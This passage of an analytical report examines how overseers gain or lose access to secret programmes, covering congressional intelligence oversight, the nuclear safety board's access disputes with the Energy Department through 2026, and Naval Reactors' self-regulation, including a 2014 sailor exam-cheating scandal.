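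No public evidence shows that the revocations ended a congressional inquiry. Bitar worked in a senator's personal office, and the intelligence committees have their own staff. But if a senator has only two cleared aides and the executive revokes one clearance, the senator loses half of that cleared staff and cannot restore the clearance. Other aides who might later want a job in an intelligence agency also have a reason to avoid offending the executive.

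Members of Congress have no clearance to lose, but an agency can still keep them out of its buildings. In September 2025 Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, was due to meet officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images. The visit was called off three days beforehand, after Laura Loomer, a far-right activist, attacked the plan online. *Mark Warner says spy agency visit canceled over posts by Laura Loomer* (Robertson and Strobel, 2025) reported that Warner blamed the defence secretary's office. The Pentagon replied that it had rescheduled the visit so that both parties could take part, according to Cville Country's *Sen. Mark Warner blocked from a scheduled meeting*. Warner had made more than a dozen similar visits under presidents of both parties, so requiring both parties to attend would have been new. It would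 have been legal, because the intelligence committees' right to information does not include a right to enter an agency.

### Whether overseers leak

Agencies defend their control over access by arguing that overseers leak, and some have. Someone gave the journalist Daniel Schorr a secret House report on the intelligence agencies, and after the House voted in January 1976 not to publish it, he passed it to the Village Voice, which printed it in February. Senator Patrick Leahy left the Senate intelligence committee in 1987 after letting a reporter see an unreleased draft on the Iran affair. In 1995 Robert Torricelli, a member of the House committee, made public the allegation about the CIA's informant in Guatemala. James Wolfe, the Senate committee's former security director, pleaded guilty in 2018 to lying to the FBI about his contacts with reporters, though prosecutors did not charge him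 with disclosing classified information.

Many of the best-known leaks came from the executive branch. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, has said he told The New York Times about the warrantless surveillance, which the administration had kept from most members of the intelligence committees. Oliver North complained to the Iran-Contra investigators that members of Congress had leaked details of an operation against hijackers, and Newsweek then identified North as a source of that leak. Chelsea Manning, a soldier, Reality Winner, a contractor, and Jack Teixeira, an airman, all went to prison for disclosing secrets. Gabbard's published list of 37 names reportedly included a CIA officer working under cover. Warner said his planned visit was classified too, so someone who knew about it must have told Loomer.

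These examples don't establish who is more likely to leak. Roughly four million Americans have held clearances in recent years, and perhaps 2,000 people in Congress have regular access to secrets. If those numbers are about right and Congress accounted for one leak in a hundred, people there would be leaking at about 20 times the rate of other clearance holders. But most of the four million never see anything newsworthy, so that comparison is unfair to Congress. It would be fairer to compare the officials cleared for a single programme with the members of Congress and staff who also knew about it, but no public data allow that.

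The agencies' argument is strongest for a small operation that few officials know about. It supports vetting overseers and recording who has seen what, but not letting the agency under review choose the overseers. An inspector general's auditor or a committee lawyer can pass the same background check as the agency's own staff, and the CIA was willing to show the interrogation files to contractors it had hired for the purpose.

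### Remedies that governments have tried

Giving access by office works well for members of Congress because it takes one decision away from the executive. Extending it to aides would be harder to justify, since voters do not choose them and members can hire anyone. Senator Chris Murphy proposed a more modest change but withdrew it. His amendment, reproduced in POGO's *Appendix* (2020), would have given each senator on a committee overseeing secret programmes one personal aide cleared for compartmented intelligence.

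Congress could also have an outside body clear its staff. Congress's own security offices already process clearance applications and investigate suspected breaches, but they do not make the final decision. Governments also control who oversees them in other settings. The Cabinet Office has controlled the staff of Britain's parliamentary intelligence committee, and American nuclear law lets officials refuse a safety inspector who lacks a need to know. An independent clearing body would have to apply standards that the agencies trusted, or the agencies might share less.

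A 2004 law set a target for ordinary clearances of deciding 90 per cent of applications within an average of 60 days. The law does not cover the separate decision to read someone into a compartment, which stopped the ethics office in 2006. A deadline would help more if the overseer got access when the agency missed it, because an agency that wants to delay can miss a target with little consequence.

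Appeals are the weakest of these remedies at present. A 1995 executive order gives people who lose a clearance written reasons, a chance to reply and an appeal to a panel, but the head of an agency can withhold these rights on national security grounds. Whistleblowers who think a revocation was retaliation can ask a panel of inspectors general to review it, though the panel can only recommend a remedy. In their letter to Gabbard, the House Democrats asked whether the 37 had been given any chance to appeal, though someone who has not been told what she did wrong would have little to say in an appeal.

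None of these changes would have prevented the search of the Senate's computers, because the committee staff using them were all already cleared. Feinstein argued that the CIA could not have removed documents if the committee had read them in the Senate, which has vaults approved for Top Secret and special access material. The CIA would probably then have insisted on deleting names and locations before handing the documents over, and the committee might have spent its first year in court. A signed agreement that barred the agency from the committee's drive and referred any suspected breach to a third party would have caused both sides less trouble.

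## Access without power to enforce: the nuclear safety board and Order 140.1

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) checks safety at the American sites that make and maintain nuclear weapons and store the resulting waste. The law gives it an unusually wide right to inspect, but it cannot fine anyone, halt an operation or order a repair. The Department of Energy owns the sites, regulates their safety itself and decides whether to follow the Board's advice. For most of three decades, the Department gave the Board's staff the access they asked for. The Department restricted that access in 2018, relented after Congress amended the law, and imposed new restrictions in 2026, when the Board had only one member left.

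Congress created the Board in 1988. Pressure to maintain a strong nuclear deterrent had put production ahead of safety at the weapons sites, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl made lawmakers doubt that the department could regulate itself. They put the Board outside the department, perhaps because they expected an internal regulator to compromise safety for the weapons programme's goals.

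### What the Board can do

The president nominates the Board's five members and the Senate confirms them. They must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The Board had about 90 staff in 2019 and about 110 in 2025, most of them in technical jobs. The staff cover roughly 100 facilities at ten sites, where contractors do most of the work. The Navy's reactor programme is outside the Board's remit.

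Five of the ten sites have resident inspectors: Hanford in Washington state, Los Alamos in New Mexico, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Pantex in Texas and Savannah River in South Carolina. Each of the five normally has two, according to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020). They watch daily operations and write weekly reports, which the Board publishes. A resident inspector is much more likely than the drone inspector to notice something nobody has told her about, because she is there when the work happens. But two people cannot watch a whole site, and they depend on documents and meetings to know where to look.

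The Board tries to settle safety concerns informally. If that fails, or the problem is large, it can send the Energy Secretary a formal recommendation. The Secretary does not have to follow it, but must accept or reject it in writing, publish the reasons and send them to Congress. He must prepare a plan for carrying out anything he accepts. The Board can also legally require him to report on a particular matter.

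In January 2024, for example, the Board sent the department a recommendation about moving radioactive material around Los Alamos. The Board had found that the site was not analysing some possible accidents, such as a vehicle going off a steep cliff, and that its safety controls were inadequate.

A recommendation can work even if the department's first response is poor. In February 2019 the Board issued one about hazards in nuclear explosive work at Pantex, where workers assemble and dismantle weapons. The department wrote its plan without consulting the Board's staff, who found that the plan did not address the problem. The Board repeated the recommendation and held a public meeting that December, and the department agreed to write a new plan. In September 2020 the Board said the new plan addressed its concerns.

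The Board had less success with the Savannah River facilities that handle tritium, a radioactive gas used in weapons. The department rejected the Board's 2019 recommendation on safety at these facilities. In October 2023 the Board instead asked for an annual report and briefing on improvements there, such as protection for nearby workers if an earthquake started a fire. The Board did not receive the report due in April 2026.

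### The manual and the case against it

From 1996 a departmental manual governed how staff dealt with the Board. The department wrote the first version with the Board. Under the last version, from 2001, staff were to cooperate fully and give the Board ready access to facilities, people and information. It also described how the two agencies should work together on a plan after the Secretary accepted a recommendation.

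The department had reasons to replace the manual, parts of which were wrong. For instance, it gave the Board authority to accept or reject the department's plans, which the statute does not do. Officials tried to rewrite the manual in 2006, 2009 and 2011 but did not finish.

They also thought it blurred the line between the department, which is responsible for safety, and the Board, which only advises. In 2006 the Energy Secretary warned staff never to confuse advice with authority. An official commission reported in 2015 that laboratories sometimes mistook the Board's remarks for formal recommendations and followed them. In 2017 directors of the national laboratories wrote that the department had let the Board become the de facto regulator of all its operations, including work unrelated to nuclear weapons.

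The complaint was fair, but it was largely about how the department and its laboratories reacted to the Board. The department could have told laboratory managers they were free to disregard an inspector's casual remarks. Restricting what inspectors could see did not address that problem.

The new order came out of a regulatory reform drive that President Trump launched in February 2017. The department decided to treat the manual as a regulation under that drive, and in September its deputy secretary authorised a "realignment" of relations with the Board, partly to cut costs. A team began drafting in October. The Board formally asked for the draft in December, but the department did not provide it until 26 April 2018. The Board's chairman sent informal suggestions on 7 May. The department accepted some of them and issued Order 140.1 a week later.

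### What Order 140.1 changed

The Board had four main objections to the order.

- **Who counts as the public.** The Board's task was to protect "public health and safety". The order defined this as the health and safety of people outside the site boundaries, which left out everyone working at the sites.
- **Which facilities are covered.** The department sorts nuclear facilities by how far the harm from an accident could spread. The order did not apply to those where it expected serious effects only in the immediate area, or none.
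- **Who decides what the Board needs.** The statute promised access to whatever "the Board considers necessary". The order dropped those words and promised access "as necessary", so the department could make that judgment.
- **Drafts and internal discussions.** The order allowed the department to withhold documents it had not yet approved for release, and to keep the Board out of meetings about them.

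The order also let officials refuse requests that they thought would breach the Privacy Act, which limits the release of personal records.

The facility exemption depended on a definition of the public that excluded workers. Department officials told GAO that an accident at one of the exempt facilities could harm only workers on the site, and that the Board had no authority over their safety.

The department's past conduct made its definition hard to defend. The Board had said in its first annual report, in 1991, that the public included workers. From 1992 to 2015, the department's reports to Congress routinely discussed the Board's role in worker safety. Since 1990, the Board had made at least seven recommendations on the subject, and the department had accepted all of them without questioning the Board's authority. A department lawyer objected in 2012, so the argument was not new in 2018,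 but it had never been the department's settled view.

### The hearings and the closed meetings at Pantex

The Board held three public hearings on the order, in Washington in August and November 2018 and in Albuquerque in February 2019. After the first, the Board's chairman wrote to the Energy Secretary that the order "wrongly attempts to diminish" the Board's ability to do its job. At the November hearing, a senior official argued that the order could not limit the Board's access because it instructed only the department's own staff. The Secretary replied to the chairman in December that the order was consistent with the law and did not hinder cooperation.

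This argument was formally correct but inadequate, because the Board relies on the department's staff to hand over documents. The Board's chairman, Bruce Hamilton, was more moderate when he testified to Congress in April 2019. He saw little direct risk to access, since the Board does not have to obey the department's orders. But he worried that the Board might have to use stronger tools such as subpoenas, which would slow its work.

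By then the Board's staff had lost access to some meetings. At Pantex, groups of specialists regularly examine nuclear explosive operations for gaps in safety. They watch demonstrations, hear briefings, deliberate and write a report. The Board's staff had sat in on the deliberations since at least 1993. In the spring of 2018 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that runs the weapons programme, told them they could no longer attend.

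NNSA argued that the specialists needed to speak freely, and pointed out that its own senior leaders also stayed away from the deliberations. It offered to brief the Board afterwards. The Board answered that it could not analyse the process independently using only other people's descriptions of it.

Both sides had reasonable arguments. An engineer may hesitate to call a colleague's procedure dangerous in front of an outside inspector. But inspectors had attended for 25 years, and nobody seems to have produced evidence that they had inhibited anyone. A briefing is also likely to leave out what an inspector would want to know, such as a worry that one specialist raised and the others dismissed. In October 2019 the Board directed its staff to attend every phase of the studies. NNSA let them back into the deliberations in April 2020, on a trial basis and only as observers.

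### How GAO tested the order

GAO began its review in August 2019, after congressional committees asked for one. Its auditors compared the order with the statute, and used decades of reports and letters to establish how the two agencies had normally worked together. They interviewed inspectors, officials and contractors at all five sites with resident inspectors, and visited Los Alamos, Pantex and Savannah River. They picked those three partly because the Board had already complained of denials or delays there, so their examples show what could go wrong under the order but can't be used to estimate how often it did.

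GAO concluded that several provisions of the order conflicted with the statute as it stood in 2018. The department replied that GAO had given no basis for this conclusion. The department had supplied a draft legal opinion, which it never finalised, arguing that "public" excluded workers. GAO answered that the opinion did not explain why the department had changed its position on workers and did not address the other conflicts.

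The most useful evidence on delays came from Savannah River, where NNSA works alongside another part of the department, the Office of Environmental Management, which cleans up old nuclear waste. GAO obtained records of the Board's document requests to both offices from January 2017 to July 2020.

The cleanup office received about 3,700 requests and dealt with the vast majority. Its contractors could answer the Board directly as long as they kept the office informed. NNSA received only about 550 requests, but its median response time rose notably after the order took effect in May 2018. Five senior managers, including the head of the site office, had to review each document before it went to the Board's headquarters.

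Both offices were working under the same order, so the order alone cannot explain the difference. The roles were reversed at Los Alamos, where the cleanup office sent every document through a single central authority and became slower, while NNSA let contractors reply directly. The extra approvals probably caused most of the delay. The order did not require them, though it may have encouraged managers to add them.

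The department said it had an efficient process and had given the Board more than 4,000 documents in the two years after the order. That figure includes documents that arrived late, so it doesn't measure delays. Senior officials told GAO they had not known of any significant delays before the Board wrote to the Secretary in January 2020, although the Board's records showed that it had already raised them. The January letter listed five overdue requests at Los Alamos, some four months old, and a letter in May listed ten at Savannah River. Most or all of the documents arrived soon after each letter, which suggests that nobody had a strong reason to withhold them.

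The order also left some contractors unsure whether they could talk to an inspector without a department official in the room. One contractor's liaison with the Board at Hanford learned of the order only shortly before GAO's interview in January 2020, about 20 months after the order was issued. Where contractors didn't know about the order, inspectors might have noticed no change, while inspectors elsewhere waited months for a document.

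### The access clause before and after 2019

Congress amended the Board's statute on 20 December 2019, 19 months after the department issued the order.

| Subject | Statute in 2018 | Order 140.1 | Statute since December 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of access | "Ready access" | "Ready access" | "Prompt and unfettered access" |
| Who judges what is necessary | The Board | Not stated, so in effect the department | The Board |
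| Workers' safety | "Public" not defined | Excluded | Expressly included |
| Lower-hazard facilities | No exemption | Exempt | Access whatever the hazard category |
| Drafts and deliberations | No restriction | Department may refuse | Access confirmed, but the Board may not publish protected material |
| Grounds for refusing a person | No clearance, or no need for the information | Adds unapproved drafts, privileged records and privacy | Only the original two |
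| Reports on refusals | None | None | The Board and the department each report to Congress every six months |

Much of the new wording in the 2019 amendment confirmed what GAO believed the law already meant. Congress had done much the same for inspectors general in 2016. The amendment also strengthened the department's position in one respect, because the rule against publishing protected material gave officials some assurance that a draft would not appear on the Board's website.

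Congress told the department to work with the Board on a new order, but the department drafted one on its own and sent it to the Board in February 2020. Two days later the chairman replied that the draft would resolve the Board's legal concerns. Order 140.1A took effect on 15 June and dropped the provisions that GAO had found inconsistent with the statute.

### The need-to-know exception and the written agreement

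The amended law still lets the Secretary refuse information to anyone who lacks a clearance or access authorisation from the Secretary, or who does not need the information for their duties. These are the ordinary conditions for seeing secret information, but here the head of the department being inspected decides whether the inspectors meet them.

In a March 2020 memorandum to its staff, the Board interpreted the clause as covering individuals, not the agency as a whole. On this reading, the Secretary could stop one of the Board's accountants from reading about a weapon's components, but could not declare that nobody at the Board needed to know about them. Some of the department's lawyers suggested to GAO that the clause might allow refusals on broader grounds, but they did not define those grounds, and the department had no written interpretation of it.

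The Board's reading fits the statute better, because Congress let the Board decide what information it needs. If the Secretary could use the clause to decide that none of the Board's inspectors needed a document, he could overrule the Board whenever he liked, and the rest of the section would have little effect.

GAO recommended that the agencies settle the question in a written agreement, and they signed one in February 2022 and a supplement in June. The documents covered access to facilities, people and information, including electronic access to some site databases. GAO also recommended better training on the new order, but the department refused, saying its existing training was adequate.

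In 2026 the department stopped following parts of the agreement. No outside body could enforce it, so the Board could do little except complain to the Secretary and Congress.

### How the Board lost its members

The law that improved the Board's access in 2019 also made the Board more likely to run out of members, because it barred them, in most cases, from staying on after their terms ended. Officials told GAO that this was meant to remove members who would not work with their colleagues. Two outside reviews in 2018 had blamed the Board's poor performance mainly on a divisive and dysfunctional relationship among its members. Staff engagement and satisfaction rose from about 39 out of 100 in 2017 to 70 by 2024.

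Turnover works only if somebody appoints replacements. The two members serving in 2025 told GAO that their nominations and confirmations had each taken more than a year. A five-year term starts when the previous one expires, even if the seat is empty. The most recently confirmed member was sworn in nearly two years into her term and cannot serve a second term.

The Board needs three members for a quorum. It had only two from October 2023 to July 2024, the first time it had lacked a quorum. It lost its quorum again on 31 January 2025, when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired, according to a DNFSB (2025) press release. The vice chairman, Thomas Summers, became acting chairman, but his term ended that October. The law would have let him stay on to preserve a quorum, but the Board had already lost its quorum. If the Senate had confirmed one more member by then, the Board could have kept three.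 His departure left only one member, Patricia Lee. Her term appears to run until about the end of 2027, so without new appointments the Board could then have no members.

GAO warned in September 2025 that a Board with one member could not issue recommendations or hold hearings. It also reported that, under the statute, an agency that has lacked a quorum for a year can essentially offer only non-binding advice. The Board reached that one-year mark on 31 January 2026. It had issued its last recommendation, on the Los Alamos vehicles, two years earlier.

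The staff can still visit sites, ask for documents and publish their findings. Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB plans to remain active safety monitor, it stresses in DOE letter* reported that the Board had told the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, that it would continue its work with a single member. But the Board could no longer call senior officials to a public hearing in response to a refusal, as it had in 2018.

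The effect on binding reports is less clear. In DNFSB (2026), a letter to Wright dated 29 April, Lee demanded a report within 30 days on the department's refusals to give access. She relied on the section that makes such demands binding, and argued that some of the chair's powers and Board functions had been validly delegated. If the Board could by then give only non-binding advice, Wright may have had no duty to answer. That argument is much weaker for demands the Board made while it had a quorum. In January 2022, the Board required annual reports on how the department prevents accidental nuclear chain reactions, which can kill workers. The department missed the report due in January 2026 without explanation.

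### Access withdrawn in 2026

The six-monthly reports that Congress introduced in 2019 are a rare public record of how an overseer's access has changed. DNFSB (2025), the July 2025 report, recorded no denials. DNFSB (2026), which covers the second half of that year, also recorded no formal denials, but the board complained of late responses. In the next report, dated 10 July 2026, the board listed eight explicit denials and called its access problems the most significant in its history (DNFSB, 2026).

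Some of the refusals followed a memorandum that two senior department officials sent to site managers on 10 March. They told staff not to give the Board drafts of safety standards or other deliberative information. Staff who thought a request might fall outside the Board's authority, or who were unsure, were to provide nothing and refer the request to headquarters and the lawyers. At Savannah River and Los Alamos, extra approvals had slowed the Board's requests even when nobody objected to them. The memorandum introduced a similar step at every site for any request that staff had doubts about.

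| What the Board asked for | Reason for refusal |
|---|---|
| To listen to NNSA's regular safety call with its sites | The call was only for NNSA staff and contractors |
| Full versions of safety reports and schedules from the Nevada test site (two requests) | Parts concerned facilities outside the Board's remit |
| Weekly reports from the Y-12 weapons plant at Oak Ridge | They contained deliberative information |
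| To observe planning meetings on repairs and upgrades | The meetings were predecisional and largely about other facilities |
| Technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from safety rules at Pantex | The reviews were for internal use |
| To observe meetings on planned nuclear experiments in Nevada | An "internal review" had decided against it |
| Schedules for those experiments | The information went beyond the Board's mission |

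The Board had long received several of these routinely, and its staff had observed the planning meetings for ten years. The staff sometimes learned of a change only when the material stopped coming. In February NNSA also cut off their access to the Nevada databases without telling them, much as Homeland Security had done to its inspector general three months earlier.

The Board listed another 17 overdue items that the department had neither provided nor formally refused, and called them "constructive denials". The 2019 law requires the Board to report requests that the Secretary has denied, so without this label the department could avoid reported denials by never answering.

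One overdue request shows how delay can amount to refusal. The Board asked for a list, due by 18 December 2025, of the regulations that the department was considering letting expire, but received nothing. In May 2026 the department issued a rule adding expiry provisions to several regulations, which made the request pointless. The Board was also still waiting for a memorandum about ending the principle that workers' radiation doses should be as low as reasonably achievable.

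### Whether the department could lawfully refuse

The department has a serious argument about the limits of the Board's remit. The Board oversees defence nuclear facilities, and many of the department's buildings are not in that category. The statute also excludes "the safety of atomic weapons" from the Board's functions. The department's lawyers might say that if the Board alone decided what it needed, it could demand papers about a solar energy laboratory.

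But the memorandum left out the next sentence of the statute, which gives the Board access to any information on atomic weapons that it needs for its functions. The two agencies had long accepted that the Board oversaw the assembly and disassembly of weapons but did not review their designs.

A dispute at Pantex falls close to that line. In early 2026 the Board's staff were reviewing the electrical testers that workers use on nuclear explosives, because a stray current could be very dangerous. NNSA met the staff twice, then suspended its help on 11 March while it considered whether the testers were within the Board's remit. A lawyer could reasonably ask that question, but four months later NNSA had not answered it and the Board had been unable to do the review.

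The department has a weaker case on drafts. It argued that the Board may review only standards that are "currently applicable". Congress had rejected much the same restriction in 2019, when it confirmed the Board's access to deliberative information, and the department accepted that access in its own Order 140.1A. The memorandum also invoked the executive privileges of the president and the Secretary, which might in principle override a statute. But the Board is part of the executive branch and may not publish protected drafts, so showing the Board a draft is very different from giving one to Congress or the press.

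If the department's view prevailed, the Board would read a safety rule only after it took effect, even if the department published every final rule on time. The Board could still criticise the rule, but by then sites might already have changed their procedures and equipment to match.

None of the eight refusals cited a missing clearance. Only the last reason in the table, that the schedules went beyond the Board's mission, comes close to a claim that the Board's staff did not need the information. The law also gives the Secretary the power to refuse, but NNSA made these decisions. In April, Lee had asked Wright to grant the requests or formally deny them himself, and Wright had not replied by July. If Lee's account is accurate, most of the refusals count as evasion, because the department withheld information without properly using the clause that might have allowed it to.

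Some career officials instead said they had not responded because the Board had no quorum. Lee replied that the department's duty to cooperate does not depend on a quorum. The statute supports her, since it requires full cooperation with the Board and its access clause sets no minimum number of members. The department might answer that one person cannot decide what "the Board considers necessary", though for decades the staff had made most requests without a vote by the members. In 2025 department officials had told GAO that the state of the Board did not affect their daily dealings with it.

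### The position in late 2026

The Board still had one member in late August 2026, according to a campaigning post on nuclear-news, *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026). Neugeboren (2026) reported on 23 November, in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, that the Board still lacked full access to the Nevada site, where it had been seeking unredacted reports, operational databases and schedules of very hazardous work.

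The Board has not linked any accident to the lost access. It is concerned that the department is increasing weapons production and rewriting safety rules while outside inspectors see less of both. On 13 August the department announced that it had revised 46 operating directives and cancelled four others under an initiative called Project Velocity. The department presented this as a shift from checking procedures to judging performance. The shift could remove some rules that add cost without making anyone safer, but the Board would normally comment on this kind of change beforehand.

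Some members of Congress have objected. Senator Patty Murray of Washington, where Hanford is located, said it was crucial that the Board could enter nuclear facilities and investigate, according to a news report reposted by the campaign group SRS Watch. A letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) on 20 November asked the department's acting inspector general, who, like the Board, cannot order changes, to find out who had shaped Project Velocity and whether anyone had assessed the risks.

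## Regulation from inside the programme: Naval Reactors

The Department of Energy and the Navy jointly run the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, or Naval Reactors, which the nuclear safety board does not oversee. The programme designs, buys and tests the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers, and trains the sailors who run them. It also writes and enforces the safety rules, most of which are classified. It is the strongest American case for an internal regulator, meaning a safety authority inside the organisation that runs the hazardous work.

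An internal regulator's staff already know that the programme exists and do not need to be read in, so they avoid the drone inspector's first problem. But they work for the person responsible for delivering the reactors whose safety they judge.

Congress ended this arrangement for civilian reactors. The Atomic Energy Commission, created in 1946, both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. *U.S. Federal Oversight of Nuclear Reactors by NRC, DOE, and DoD* (Ponangi and Lutz, 2025) describes how this dual role went wrong after a group of utilities applied in 1956 to build an experimental reactor in Michigan. The commission's expert advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, warned that there was not yet enough information to be sure the reactor would not endanger the public. The commission withheld the warning from its oversight committee in Congress and from Michigan's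 governor, then issued a conditional permit. In 1974 Congress gave the regulation of civilian reactors to a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The naval programme stayed with the part of government that built reactors, and it needs no NRC licence.

### Executive Order 12344

President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344 on 1 February 1982. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who founded the programme, retired that year after more than 33 years in charge. The order's stated purpose was to preserve the structure and practices the programme had developed. Its text appears in Title 50 of the U.S. Code.

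Under the order, one person heads both the Navy's part of the programme and the Energy Department's. The director may be a civilian or a naval officer, but must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion. The Secretary of the Navy and the Secretary of Energy appoint the director for eight years, with the president's approval. Both must agree to shorten or extend the term. This protects the director from a single Secretary who is impatient about a late ship, but probably not from a president, who can put pressure on both Secretaries.

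The director has direct access to both Secretaries and to the staff who supervise, operate or maintain the reactors. The job covers everything from research and design to repair and disposal. It includes setting and enforcing safety standards for crews, workers and the public, as well as procurement, finance, security and public information. The director therefore sets the safety rules, funds compliance with them and controls much of what outsiders learn about whether the reactors comply.

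In 1984 Congress required the order to stay in force until changed by law, so a president cannot revoke it alone. Congress kept the order in force in 1999, when it moved the Energy Department's half of the programme into the new National Nuclear Security Administration.

### How the programme checks itself

The most detailed public account of the checks comes from NASA (2003), which studied the Navy's submarine programmes to improve its own safety. Naval Reactors then had about 380 people at headquarters, 300 of them engineers, and another 240 in field offices. The director had 25 section heads under him. Some ran a technical area, such as valves or reactor physics, and others were project officers for particular ships.

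Suppose an engineer at one of the programme's two laboratories wants to change how crews test a cooling pump. She must recommend the change in writing, without first asking headquarters what it would accept, and include any colleague's dissent. At headquarters, the engineer responsible for the pump drafts a reply and sends it to every section the change might affect. Each reviewer has to be satisfied about their own speciality and about the change as a whole. The director gets a pink copy of the draft and can put it on hold. If the reviewers cannot agree, the dissenters write down their objections and the director decides.

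A technical section head takes the lead on such a question and consults the project officer. Naval Reactors also manages its own reactor work, to keep a ship's budget and schedule from affecting reactor safety. One of the 25 sections specialises in safety analysis. It has no equipment to deliver, so it has less reason to trade safety against cost. But it has no special veto, and if it loses an argument with another section, it can only take the matter to the director.

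The field offices had about 70 people at each laboratory and between 6 and 20 at each shipyard. At the shipyards, they make unannounced checks on any of the three daily shifts and can stop an unsafe operation. They work for headquarters, not the shipyard manager, so a manager who wanted to keep a problem quiet would have to hide it from them. The head of each office speaks privately with the director at least every two weeks.

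Sailors who operate reactors must requalify every two years. A separate examining board also visits each ship annually, sets written tests for the whole engineering department and watches the crew handle simulated emergencies. The board reports to the ship's commanders and to Naval Reactors at the same time, though it uses standards set by the director.

Crews and laboratories must also report departures from normal operation, including some administrative mistakes. By 1991 the programme's nine land-based training reactors had produced about 12,000 such reports, many about things like blown fuses and loose wires. Headquarters engineers review each report, and other crews receive it so that they can avoid the same mistake. The theory is that serious accidents grow out of small, uncorrected faults.

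### Review by outsiders

The NRC and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards review the safety of new naval reactor designs. They reviewed the Virginia-class submarine's reactor in 2002, according to a presentation by the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program. NASA found that no other outside body assessed the reactors' safety. Neither body can stop a design, because the programme needs no licence. GAO (1991) described the programme's dealings with the NRC as voluntary and found that the programme had acted on some of the NRC's comments.

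The advisory committee's role has since narrowed. After a presidential order in May 2025 cut its work to the legal minimum, it no longer starts reviews on its own initiative. Naval reactors remain within its scope only "when requested", according to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Summary Report* (2025).

Environmental regulators have a firmer position. Federal and state agencies inspect the laboratories for pollution and hazardous waste, but when GAO visited, the programme had only recently begun to admit some of them.

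### The safety record

The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025) reports 97 reactors in operation and more than 7,600 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor in service for one year). Its ships have travelled over 177 million miles on nuclear power. NASA reported in 2003 that the programme had never had a reactor accident, and the programme has announced none since.

This is a very good record, but it does not prove the risk is negligible. If the true rate were one accident in every 2,500 reactor-years, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 7,600. With 97 reactors, that rate would mean an accident roughly every 26 years. The calculation assumes that all the reactors are alike and that the public would have heard about any accident.

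The record also covers only reactors. The Navy lost two nuclear-powered submarines with everyone aboard, the Thresher in 1963 and the Scorpion in 1968, but neither loss counts as a reactor accident. Even a safe reactor shutdown can leave a sinking submarine without the power to climb.

### A model for NASA

In February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blamed NASA's organisation and culture as much as the foam that had struck the shuttle. Managers responsible for cost and schedule also controlled the technical requirements and could waive them. The investigators offered three better models: Naval Reactors, the Navy's SUBSAFE programme for preventing submarines from flooding, and a non-profit corporation that checks Air Force rockets before launch. They recommended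 that an authority independent of programme managers make decisions about technical requirements and safety.

Naval Reactors fits that recommendation less well than the other two. Its engineers have more authority than its project officers, but both report to a director responsible for delivering reactors. Under SUBSAFE, a manager who wants to depart from a requirement needs approval from engineers outside his chain of command. NASA's study concluded that Naval Reactors was organised more like the shuttle programme than like SUBSAFE. At a public meeting that October, a speaker explaining the investigators' findings said the Navy's checks and balances had worked well, "particularly with their SUBSAFE issues", according to a Department of Energy transcript.

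The Columbia investigation therefore supports letting engineers overrule schedules. It gives weaker support for letting one organisation both build and regulate.

### How much outsiders have verified

Much of the praise for Naval Reactors relies on information from the programme itself. NASA based its description largely on meetings with the programme's staff, and the head of the programme's reactor safety section signed the report to confirm that the description was accurate. The nuclear safety board's letter commending the programme in September 2003 cited the programme's own annual reports and the NASA study (DNFSB, 2003). The Columbia investigators had good reason to be wary of such evidence, because NASA's first briefings to them had described a cautious organisation in which any employee could halt an operation. They found that this "did not reflect reality".

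GAO's 1991 review is the main exception. It followed allegations about overexposure to radiation, unsafe reactor design and careless waste disposal. The auditors wrote to more than 4,000 workers at one laboratory and its contractors, inviting them to report problems outside working hours. They checked radiation records going back to 1967 and found that nobody had exceeded the federal annual limit. They also read more than 1,700 of the 12,000 incident reports, including all those about certain safety systems and all those since January 1988. None described an accident that had damaged a reactor's fuel. GAO found no basis for the claims of unsafe conditions, though past activities had left some pollution that needed continued monitoring.

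The auditors also asked whether the programme used secrecy to hide its problems. They found some wrongly classified documents, but these were no more embarrassing than the unclassified ones. They thought secrecy had still made the public more suspicious.

This is good evidence about the laboratories and training reactors in 1991, but little evidence about ships at sea or the programme today. GAO had also investigated one of the training sites in 1980, after two former instructors made 17 allegations about it (GAO 1980). Both inquiries began with complaints, so they were no substitute for regular inspection.

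A serious reactor accident would be hard to hide. More than 158,000 people have trained as operators, and the ships visit over 150 ports in more than 50 countries, some of which would presumably detect a release of radiation. The claim that there have been no major accidents is therefore fairly credible. The same evidence is less reassuring about near misses, because only a few people might know about them.

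### The cheating ring at Charleston

In 2014 the Navy discovered that sailors at its nuclear training site in Charleston, South Carolina, had been cheating on the exams that qualified them as instructors. A file of old exams and answers had probably gone missing between 2004 and 2006 (Bradley, *34 Sailors Expelled After Naval Reactors Cheating Investigation*, 2014), and sailors had passed it around for at least seven years. The investigation implicated 78 sailors (CBS News, *Navy kicks out 34 for cheating on nuclear training tests*). The Navy expelled at least 34, and another 10 were under criminal investigation that August (PBS, *Navy kicks out 34 for nuke cheating ring*, 2014).

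The programme's audits and on-site representatives had not uncovered the ring. A sailor reported it after seeing news of a similar scandal in the Air Force, according to Arkansas Online. The accused told the programme's director, Admiral John Richardson, that they had seen little risk of being caught. The Press Herald reported an earlier case in 2010 involving reactor operators on the submarine USS Memphis.

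Richardson replied that there was "never any question" about the safe operation of the reactors, AccessWDUN reported. He believed the cheating had stayed within one unit, which helped to explain why it lasted so long. The sailors had also served at sea before returning as instructors, so their qualifications did not depend only on stolen answers. He may well have been right. But the exams were one of the safeguards behind the programme's claim to be safe, and the official responsible for them was also the one assuring the public that their failure had done no harm.

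### Rickover's influence

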